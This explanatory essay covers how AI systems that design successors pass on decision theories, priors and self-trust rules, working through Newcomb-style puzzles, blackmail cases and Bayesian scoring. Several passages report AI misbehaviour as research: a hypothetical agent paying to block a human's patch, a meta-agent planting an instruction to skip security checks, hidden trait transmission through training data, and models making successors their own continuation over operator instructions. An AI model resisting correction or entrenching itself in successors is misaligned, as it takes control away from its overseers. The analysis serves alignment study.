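# How AI systems that design their successors may pass on decision theories, priors and rules of self-trust

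## What one AI can hand on to the next

An AI system that helps design another also helps determine how the new one weighs evidence, chooses actions and decides when to rely on its own conclusions. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers studied this influence using idealised agents that rewrite their own code. It became a practical concern once language models began writing code and training data for later models. This influence can occur without anyone intending it, as a small invented case shows.

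An engineer asks an AI to build a smaller AI that will warn towns along a river of floods. The request covers speed, cost and accuracy on past floods, but it doesn't mention very unlikely hypotheses, such as a hidden crack in the upstream dam. The designing AI would give that hypothesis a probability of about one in a billion. To make the smaller AI faster, it drops every hypothesis with a prior probability below one in a million. The records contain no burst dam, so test scores stay the same and the engineer accepts the smaller AI.

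The cut-off matters later, when new evidence arrives. For each piece of evidence, a program that follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. If the odds on the crack start at a billion to one against, thirty independent readings that are each twice as likely with a crack as without one bring the odds to about even, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. If the crack starts at zero, no number of readings will change that. The cut-off breaks the "grain of truth" condition described in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). A Bayesian player in an endless game meets this condition if its starting beliefs give the other players' actual strategies some positive probability, and it then learns to predict those players.

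Keeping every hypothesis also causes problems. If the AI had multiplied each probability by the stakes, with no upper limit on the stakes, a message promising an enormous benefit could have swayed the program even if the odds against it were a trillion to one. Philosophers call this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone to hand over money by promising a payoff so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Either way, the program would have a policy on unlikely possibilities that the engineer never asked for.

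### Designers, successors and their commitments

The AI that does the design work is the designer, and the AI that results is the successor. A successor can be a separate program, like the flood warner, or a modified version of the designer itself. A philosophical commitment is a setting of an AI's reasoning that experience alone does not clearly show to be right or wrong. Three kinds come up again and again:

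- A decision theory is a rule that says which action is rational, given beliefs and goals. Causal decision theory favours the action with the best expected effects, evidential decision theory the action that would be the best news, and updateless decision theory the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation one is in.
- A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it sees any evidence. The flood warner's cut-off is part of its prior.
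- A self-trust rule determines when an agent relies on its own future reasoning, or on that of a successor.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The definition also covers an agent's trust in its own later self. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications, so a designer might be content with a successor's goals and still want to change how it searches for plans.

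Experience alone cannot settle which decision theory, prior or rule of self-trust an AI should use. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write a learning system as h = A(B, E), where E is the system's experience, h is the policy it learns, and B is its inductive bias, the preferences that guide its choice among policies that all fit the experience. Two systems with the same E and a different B can end up with different policies, and E alone is not enough to determine which of them chose well. A prior is one form of B. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that improve B on their own and also revise U, the function that updates B. A self-trust rule works at roughly the level of U, since it governs which revisions an agent will accept.

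The boundary is not sharp. If the dam burst, the engineer would learn a lot about the cut-off, but the program would still attribute the water to some other cause.

### Reflective stability

Only some of an agent's settings survive when it is free to change them. The LessWrong wiki entry *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard.

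An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of successors of its own kind, and reflectively stable if it approves of only those. The entry counts a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, as consistent but not stable. It will approve another satisficer, but it may just as readily approve a maximiser, which always takes the plan with the highest expected utility, because a maximiser's results should also reach that level. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in its goal, since it will try to build only other paperclip maximisers.

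People would badly want to keep some unstable properties. The forum post *Why Reflective Stability is Important* describes a hypothetical AI whose code searches over programs for exactly 100 rounds. Its programmers have proved that a search of this length cannot find a malicious program able to take over the system. More rounds would give better results, so a self-modifying AI would plausibly raise the number, and the proof would no longer apply.

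Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if agents that have them are not motivated to change them, so the properties repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. They doubt that one desirable property will usually tile by itself, because anything else that the argument for its survival relies on has to survive too. The limit of 100 rounds, for example, would last only if another property of the AI gave it a reason to leave the limit alone, and that property would have to last as well.

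An agent may also use one system of reasoning and endorse another. The essay *Reflective Bayesianism* calls an agent reflectively consistent only if the two are the same. If they differ, an AI designing a successor could presumably write the rule it endorses into the successor's code but pass on its own habits through the training examples it writes.

### Faults that ability repairs, and faults it does not

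Stability becomes a worry when several incompatible settings are all stable. Yudkowsky (2016) named this situation in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an article for the AI alignment reference site Arbital. A set of possible properties X is a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if an AI with property X₁ wants to keep X₁, and an AI with property X₂ will, other things being equal, only modify itself into designs that have X₂. An AI that reflects on its own design therefore keeps whichever of these properties it started with.

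Goals are the standard example of what one AI can hand on to the next. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows he would kill after taking it and he judges that outcome by his current values. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that would make it kind.

Yudkowsky contrasts such settings with three faults of a different kind: an AI has trouble understanding general relativity, loses to people at poker, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin. One can expect a self-improving AI to fix these without being told to, because each is a problem by the AI's own standards. Understanding physics, for example, is useful whether an AI wants to make paperclips or help people. But wanting paperclips instead of human flourishing is not a problem by a paperclip maximiser's own standards, and a better understanding of the world only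 makes it better at getting paperclips.

He then extends the argument from goals to decision theories and priors. A Bayesian agent judges a proposed successor with its own probabilities, so by default it wants copies that share its prior or an updated version of it. Vulnerability to Pascal's Mugging might therefore persist however capable the AI became, whereas a false belief about gravity would not. Yudkowsky offered this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied decision theory rather than computer vision, where a sufficiently advanced AI would in a sense correct its own mistakes.

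*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that self-modifying systems that use something close to causal decision theory would change how they make decisions, but would not converge on a satisfactory procedure. So a system can drop a flawed commitment and replace it with another flawed one.

Gandhi's refusal to change his values has exceptions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser and thumbtack maximiser that want to form an alliance. To earn each other's trust, both rewrite their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, because the alliance serves the goals they had before. Neither will put much trust in a change that the other could easily reverse, so both have a reason to make the new goals hard to remove.

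Yudkowsky's claim that such a fault does not correct itself leaves open the possibility that people can correct it. Designers might build an AI that defers to human judgment about its prior and decision theory, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the comments below the Arbital article.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

It is easy to slide from "the successor will have its designer's prior" to "the world will be stuck with a bad prior". Four claims lie along the way:

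1. The designer passes the commitment on.
2. The commitment is stable, so that an agent free to change it would keep it.
3. The commitment is mistaken.
4. Nobody can undo the mistake.

Any of them can hold while the next one fails, and the evidence for each looks quite different.

Researchers can test whether designers pass something on by varying the designer and comparing what it chooses for its successor. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) varied what a model takes "I" to mean. They trained versions of five open-weight models on plain statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They then gave each model a scenario in which it had developed a more capable successor on an operator's instructions, and asked how to configure it. The original models chose a successor that follows the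 operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor their own continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of answers. Versions that identified with their weights or running process, which a new model cannot share, did so in only 11% and 10%.

The comparison is well controlled because only the self-description differs. But each model came from a single training run and chose from fixed options in hypothetical scenarios, and no successor was built. The result is some evidence of what a designer would try to pass on, but it doesn't show that a successor would have the trait. It also concerns self-conception, which is neither a prior nor a decision theory.

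Showing that an agent is stable requires a proof, or a test that gives the agent a real chance to change. The proofs so far concern idealised agents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), for instance, shows that a utility function can prevent dangerous self-modification without penalising all self-modification. It assumes that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next do not depend on how it has modified itself, which is reasonable if the agent's internals remain intact. It is not yet known whether anything similar holds for a trained language model, for which nobody wrote down a utility function.

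Neither kind of evidence shows whether a commitment is mistaken. Gandhi's aversion to killing is as stable as a paperclip maximizer's love of paperclips. Judging a prior or a decision theory wrong requires an argument from outside the agent, and philosophers disagree about many of these arguments. Yudkowsky wrote of a decision theory that is bad "from our perspective". For many commitments, the claim that they are mistaken will be the least certain of the four.

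Whether an inherited trait is permanent depends on who can edit the successor, whether they know what to look for, and whether the successor would resist being edited. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" edits both a task-performing agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which normal security checks reject. In response, the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

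This is good evidence of inheritance, and it suggests that further improvement on ordinary tasks does not necessarily remove an inherited fault. It does not show that the fault is permanent, because a person who read the instruction could delete it. The fault was also an ordinary security bug, which anyone who knew of it would recognise as one. Pu and colleagues report that evidence of repair across successors is still limited, so it is largely unknown how often deliberate correction removes such faults.

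### The routes from designer to successor

An AI can pass a commitment on to its successor in at least five ways: through code, training data, the grading of outputs, written specifications, and the choice of experiments.

Code is the plainest thing one AI can hand on to the next. The flood warner's cut-off would take a single line. Models increasingly write such code. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. A reviewer who has a reason to look for the line can at least find it.

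Training data is harder to inspect. Anthropic says that Claude produces synthetic conversations and responses that can be used to train future versions of Claude. Such data may pass on traits that are not visible in its content. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generate only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers acquired the trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect with paraphrases of ordinary text. Training on paraphrases by a teacher that preferred a certain animal raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

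Researchers dispute how far the effect reaches. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a network. This is hard to settle for some of the original results because they came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works. Nature Asia also notes, in its summary of the owl study, that the traits were simple. Preferences for particular animals and trees are much simpler than a prior over hypotheses.

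In grading, a model ranks several possible answers, and training then makes the successor more likely to produce answers like those ranked highest. If the grader tends to prefer answers that dismiss unlikely outcomes, the successor will learn to dismiss them too, even if no answer mentions probability theory. Anthropic lists such rankings among the training material that Claude produces.

A written specification seems the natural place to settle such things openly. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and it asked earlier Claude models for input while writing it. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". That may well be wise, but it leaves a good deal to the other routes. Hao and Ho point out that a developer who declines to say what "I" refers to still gets a model with some answer,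 formed in training. The same is probably true of a model's attitude to one-in-a-billion risks.

The choice of experiments is the least visible route. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work as of August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and deciding what to test is part of research. Experts disagree about what to test. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 paired comparisons between AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude, and estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's verdicts 77% of the time. A designer that picks the experiments relies on its own sense of which possibilities are worth checking. In the flood case, an AI that puts the probability of a cracked dam at one in a billion will see little reason to run the simulation that would have exposed the cut-off.

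## A causal decision theorist builds its successor

Decision theories make a good first case because simple puzzles about money show where they disagree. The same puzzles show what kind of successor an agent following one of these theories would design.

### Newcomb's problem

The best known of these puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a fallible predictor. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty.

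Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. An agent that takes one box can be 99% sure that it contains the million, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes has only a 1% chance of the million, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

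Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates a choice only by what it causes, and nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. So CDT recommends taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so a CDT agent will usually find the opaque box empty and get only $1,000.

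An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates the choice as if the forecast had not yet been made. Committing to take one box then has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for committing to take both, so the agent takes one box, as an EDT agent does.

UDT and EDT come apart if both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. An EDT agent that can see the million has nothing more to learn from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, and so does a CDT agent. A UDT agent still takes one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that CDT and EDT agents would both accept a binding commitment to do the same if someone offered it in advance, because it would raise their expected winnings to $990,010. (The last $10 comes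 from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the agent, seeing an empty box, takes the $1,000.)

An ordinary predictor is enough for all of this. With these sums, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes experiments in which a real predictor could do well enough by using ordinary statistical patterns. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a hypothetical AI whose programmers know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

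### One designer, two possible successors

Suppose a CDT agent writes a program to choose boxes in its place, and the program gives the agent whatever it wins. Which program the agent writes depends on where the predictor gets her information.

The predictor might read the successor's code tomorrow and fill the boxes afterwards. The designer's choice of code would then affect her forecast, and through it how much money she puts in the boxes. The designer can expect $990,000 if it writes a one-boxer and $11,000 if it writes a two-boxer, so it writes a one-boxer, although it would take both boxes if it faced them itself.

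But the predictor may have scanned the designer yesterday, predicted what kind of successor it would write, and filled the boxes last night. The successor's code then cannot affect what is in the opaque box. If the designer assigns probability q to that box containing $1,000,000, it expects a one-boxer to get q × $1,000,000 and a two-boxer to get $1,000 more, so it writes a two-boxer. The designer may know that the predictor foresaw this reasoning and left the box empty. This knowledge lowers q, but the $1,000 difference doesn't depend on q.

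The same split appears when an AI is about to play against an exact copy of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, a CDT agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, its copy does too, and each scores 1. Before it is copied, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because the copy would then have the same code and each would score 2. Once the copy exists, the agent declines the same rewrite, even though its preferences haven't changed, because changing its own code no longer changes the copy's.

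"Son-of-CDT" is researchers' name for the rule that a CDT agent would adopt for itself or write into a successor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself at time t would choose to act from then on according to the plan that looked best to a causal reasoner at t. The rewritten agent will do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but just as badly as before in every one that began earlier. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *can you control the past* likewise writes that the new theory "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification".

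The date is a slight simplification, because a CDT designer's choice depends on whether its design can affect the forecast. The design can't affect a forecast made next year from an old scan of the designer. The description also assumes that other agents respond to what the successor does and not to how it thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. A CDT designer that expected a large enough reward for building an alphabetical agent would build one.

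If someone offered the successor an upgrade to UDT years later, it would refuse and keep the dividing date. The upgrade would mainly change how it responds to forecasts made before the handover. The successor believes its choices make no difference to those forecasts, so it would expect the upgrade to cost it $1,000 each time. A UDT agent would refuse the opposite change, because it would expect $11,000 instead of $990,000 from each of the same problems. Both rules therefore seem to be stable, and Yudkowsky used this pair to explain why a bad decision theory need not correct itself. Experience is unlikely to settle the disagreement, since the two agents can agree completely about how often the predictor is right.

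### What the dividing date can cost

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a more threatening example than losing $1,000,000 to a predictor, called Retro Blackmail. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its original source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly has written a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each. Once the virus is released, only a $100 million payment from the AI will deactivate it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the AI looks certain to pay. The AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

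An AI that used the opportunity to rule out paying would be safe, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and not release the virus. But a CDT agent, or anything that a CDT agent would turn itself into, reasons that the forecast is based on the old code, so nothing it does now can change the forecast. If the virus appears, refusing will cost $150 million and paying only $100 million, so the agent expects that a rule against paying would then lose it another $50 million. It therefore leaves itself unchanged, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus and collects the payment.

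The paper adds that the agent might pay as much as $49 million to prevent anyone from installing the patch. So even an AI with perfectly good goals could resist a person who noticed the weakness and tried to repair it. Anyone with the AI's original code could set the trap, which is worrying because old versions of software are easy to copy and keep.

### Counterfactual mugging

An EDT agent would also change its own theory. The standard illustration is a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which Demski and colleagues retell with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads and, if so, gives it $100.

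Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying would lose the agent $10 and gain it nothing, so CDT and EDT both advise it to refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. A UDT agent pays because it would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an agent that looks after all its possible selves together, giving up $10 in one world to gain $100 in another. In Nesov's original, the sums are $100 and $10,000, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950.

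A designer that doesn't yet know how the coin will land has to weigh both outcomes. CDT and EDT designers would therefore both want a successor that pays after heads and can't change its mind on seeing the coin.

Their successors would still differ. A CDT designer writes a payer only if Omega will examine the successor itself. If Omega is relying on an old scan of the designer, the design can't influence Omega's forecast or bring in the $100, so the designer writes a refuser. The age of the scan doesn't matter to an EDT designer, because its decision to write a payer is good evidence of what Omega foresaw. It would write a refuser only if it already knew that the coin had landed heads and the bet was lost.

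The table shows what each agent does when it faces the puzzle itself, and what a CDT agent's successor does. In puzzles marked "new code", the predictor examines the agent as it is after the handover, while in those marked "old scan", it uses a scan from before the handover.

| Puzzle | CDT | EDT | UDT | Son-of-CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, new code | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
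| Newcomb's problem, old scan | two boxes | one box | one box | two boxes |
| Transparent boxes with the million in view, new code | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging after heads, new code | refuses | refuses | pays | pays |
| Counterfactual mugging after heads, old scan | refuses | refuses | pays | refuses |

The wish to bind a successor can also lead to harm. Demski and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction, where one side promises to retaliate against any attack. CDT and EDT agents cannot make such a promise credible, because retaliating would leave them worse off once deterrence had failed. A designer in this position would have a reason to build a successor that carries out threats the designer itself would abandon.

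### Should a decision theory recommend itself?

CDT often advises agents who follow it to switch to another decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* therefore describes CDT as not "self-recommending", a term it takes from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham. Demski and colleagues call a decision theory that recommends switching to another one "in some sense inconsistent" and treat self-recommendation as a strict condition of rationality. Philosophers who defend CDT mostly accept that it gives this advice but deny that the advice counts against it.

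Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument against CDT with the usual defence of two-boxing, which compares Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers in that world get cancer more often, but smoking itself is harmless. Giving it up to avoid cancer would be foolish, and defenders of CDT say that one-boxing is foolish in the same way.

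But suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box and one to give up smoking. It will accept the first, because that commitment makes the million more likely, and decline the second, because that commitment does nothing about the lesion. So even by CDT's own standards, the two cases differ in some way that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the predictor has a model of how the agent makes decisions and the lesion does not.

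Yudkowsky and Soares propose an alternative called functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function, and asks which output would have the best results given that a good predictor's model of the agent will produce the same one. It takes one box and smokes, without having to commit to either choice beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT is reflectively stable in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions, but they have no satisfactory formal definition of fairness. Some such restriction is necessary because a predictor could punish agents for following any given theory.

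Defenders of CDT reply that irrational people sometimes do better. James Joyce, a leading defender, holds that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards people for being irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that which agent does better depends on how one compares them. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent each face transparent boxes and can see the million, the CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the FDT agent gets $1,000,000. FDT does better only if the comparison also counts how rarely a CDT agent gets to see a million.

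Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should take this into account, but he thinks the engineer's question differs from the question of what it is rational to do once the boxes are there. The distinction seems fair, but it gives a designer little help, because a designer is in exactly the engineer's position.

Elsewhere Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that people who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. In his view, such a commitment turns the future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. If he is right, CDT never recommends deciding by a different rule, only having one decision fewer to make. His account works well for a person who faces one predictor once, but it is less convincing for a successor that must handle unforeseen problems for years. Such a successor would weigh evidence, compare its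 options and pick one, which looks a lot like deciding by a rule other than CDT.

Another defence is that weakness of will is to blame. In a 2004 paper on infinite decision problems, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that the disasters they examined befall only agents who cannot bind themselves. But the ability to rewrite its own code may not protect an AI from such disasters. In Retro Blackmail, the AI can bind itself as firmly as it likes, and CDT advises it not to.

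CDT passes a plausible test of self-agreement that EDT fails. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. EDT can break this rule in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who takes one box knows that when she later learns what was in it, she will wish she had also taken the $1,000 in the other box, whether hers was full or empty. A CDT agent takes both boxes and never regrets it, though she may wish she had been built differently, so that the predictor would have expected her to take only one. That may be tolerable in a theory for people, who don't choose how they are built, but an AI that designs its successor does choose how the successor is built.

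The best-known objection to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, and it also applies to UDT. In his case, called Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will kill you if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to go right. She would have left the box empty if she had expected you to go left. Under FDT, you should go left, because agents who do so almost always find an empty box and save $100. MacAskill thinks this can't be right, because if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the better one. Defenders of FDT answer that going left is a bet at a trillion trillion to one in your favour, and that the story describes only the rare case in which the predictor errs.

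Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin, but he concedes that his opponents need not accept this. Moral philosophers face a similar difficulty with utilitarianism, which may imply that people should not think like utilitarians because they would do more good by following simple rules. Many of them conclude that a theory can be true and still be a bad one to reason with. If CDT is like that, its failure to recommend itself is a weak objection to CDT as a theory of rational choice. It is still a strong objection to building CDT into a machine, which CDT itself recommends against.

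CDT, EDT and UDT thus disagree about design less than it appears from the literature. All three favour writing a one-boxer if the predictor has yet to examine the successor, but they disagree when the predictor has already examined the designer.

### Two ways to soften the problem

Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, once one spells out how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, a rational person takes both boxes. If she is almost never wrong, Neal thinks she must be simulating the person's thoughts in full. If a good enough simulation of a mind is conscious, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends taking only that box.

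If this is right, it would blur the dividing date. A designer that thinks it might be inside the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to write a one-boxer, even if the scan took place yesterday. Neal writes about human participants and considers simulating them fantastic for now, but running a copy of a program is routine, so the argument may apply better to AI designers than to people. It works only if the simulated designer cares about money outside the simulation. It also doesn't apply if the predictor reasons about the designer's code without running it.

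Schwarz suggests instead keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. He imagines two prisoners, one a clone of the other. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. Suppose instead that she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, her silence makes their total two years rather than ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. So CDT favours silence. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone.

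Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation "practically never arises in worlds like ours". That is reasonable for humans, whom nobody can copy or inspect line by line, but an AI's makers can do both, so it may meet accurate predictors far more often. The designer would also have to anticipate each kind of problem in which CDT does badly and adjust the AI's goals separately for each.

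### The Achilles Heel hypothesis

Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a very intelligent AI might not notice such mistakes. Casper uses "Achilles Heel" to mean a decision-making flaw that design or training can introduce, that stays in the system over time, and that causes failures in unusual situations but little or no harm in ordinary ones. The Achilles Heel hypothesis is that even a superintelligent system could have stable flaws of this kind. The hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build superintelligent systems with such flaws.

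One of Casper's traps for CDT is a repeated game with two boxes. In every round, Omega predicts which box the agent will pick, puts a debt of $1 in that box and puts $3 in the other. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3, either pick looks worth $1 on average. If it thinks one box is more likely to hold the $3, picking that box looks even better. Casper concludes that a CDT agent will keep playing and lose $1 every time. It would play even if it knew from a thousand earlier rounds that Omega is never wrong. This assumes that the agent treats joining the game and picking a box as a single choice, since otherwise it could foresee its loss and stay out.

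Casper also explains how an AI might acquire a decision theory that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and most of the common methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. A system trained this way will tend to take both boxes when it can see the million, as CDT and EDT recommend. Crediting an action with the rewards of the whole episode, including earlier ones, would push the system towards updateless behaviour. A system that learns only from what actually happened will find that one-boxers end up with more money, which pushes it towards EDT. If it also learns from what the other choice would have brought, it will find that taking both boxes always yields more than taking one, which pushes it towards CDT. A developer who picks a standard algorithm for unrelated reasons could therefore determine which decision theory the system follows.

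These arguments concern what training would tend to produce, and Casper did not test them on any system, though Casper cites a proof that some reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like problems either never settle on a policy or settle on a poor one. The approach also judges a decision theory by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance. Someone who shares Schwarz's view of rationality would not count two-boxing as a flaw.

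Casper concedes that the hypothesis is weakest when applied to successors. If a decision theory is useful at all, an agent using it to decide whether to keep it should recognise the theory's mistakes. An EDT agent that expected to face the smoking problem, for instance, would rewrite itself to follow CDT. Casper concludes that most Achilles Heels are not stable by default in a system that creates successors.

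A CDT designer would remove its successor's weakness to future predictors but leave the weakness to anyone who works from an old copy of the designer. The successor would have no incentive to remove this remaining weakness. The fault would also be harder to detect than the designer's, because the successor would take one box in any new Newcomb test whose predictor read its current code. To expose it, a tester would have to base the prediction on a version of the AI from before the handover.

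## A Bayesian designer passes on its prior

A CDT designer would change part of its decision theory when it builds a successor. A Bayesian designer has less reason to change its prior, because it can only use its own probabilities to judge whether other probabilities would do better.

### Scoring a successor's forecasts

Suppose an AI is building a flood warner and thinks there is a 1% chance that the river will flood the lower town this spring. It must choose the probability that the successor will start with. One common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score: count the outcome as 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If the designer has credence p and the successor holds q, the designer's expected loss is

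p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The first term covers the case where the flood comes, and the second covers the case where it doesn't. Their sum equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only (q − p)² depends on the successor, so the expected loss is lowest when q = p. A designer with p = 0.01 expects a loss of 0.0099 from a successor with q = 0.01 and 0.25 from one with q = 0.5.

A designer that starts from 50% reaches the opposite conclusion, because it expects a loss of 0.25 from a successor that agrees with it and 0.49 from one that holds 1%. Both designers calculated correctly, but neither used any observations of the river.

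The designer would want its successor to change its 1% estimate if the river rose. For each possible gauge reading, it can repeat the calculation with the probability it would hold after that reading, and the best successor is again the one that would hold the same probability. So it wants to pass on its whole pattern of responses to evidence, including its use of Bayes' rule.

The result depends on how the designer scores forecasts. If it used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, a successor that put the chance of a flood at 1% would have an expected loss of 0.0198, and one that put it at 0% would have an expected loss of 0.01. The designer would then build a successor that is certain there will be no flood, and no rise in the river could change that forecast. An engineer might pick the plain gap just because it is easier to explain.

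Designers usually care more about what a successor does than about its score. Suppose evacuating the lower town costs $1 million and a flood without an evacuation would cost $20 million, so evacuating makes sense if the probability of a flood is above 5%. If the designer's estimate is 1%, it would expect a successor that starts at 50% to spend $1 million to prevent an expected loss of $200,000. A successor that starts at 3% would make the same decision as one that starts at 1%, which is not to evacuate. Rough agreement is therefore enough for one known decision. A designer that can't foresee the decisions has more reason to want a close match, since almost any difference could change some of them.

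### When evidence overrides the inherited number

An inherited prior does little harm if evidence soon outweighs it. If a successor starts by giving a hypothesis odds of one to a million, it needs about 20 observations that each double the odds to reach even odds. If each observation raises the odds by only a tenth, it needs about 145.

A theorem in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* limits the total error of a forecaster that mixes many hypotheses, one of them true. The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the forecaster's probabilities and those of someone who knew the truth. However long the forecaster runs, its expected total error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight that the true hypothesis had at the start. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 13.8. A completely wrong forecast would add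 2 to the total, so the expected error from this bad prior is at most that of about seven such forecasts. That is a small error for a program that predicts tomorrow's rain, but even one wrong forecast may be too many for a program that makes predictions about a dam.

The theorem gives no protection if the weight is zero, because ln(1/w) is then infinite. Evidence also cannot correct the odds between two hypotheses that make the same predictions. Each observation multiplies those odds by one, so they stay where the designer set them. Whether insects can suffer may be a question like this, if rival theories of consciousness agree about everything an instrument could record. A successor that manages farmland might then decide whether to spray insecticide based on the odds it inherited.

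### Merging of opinions

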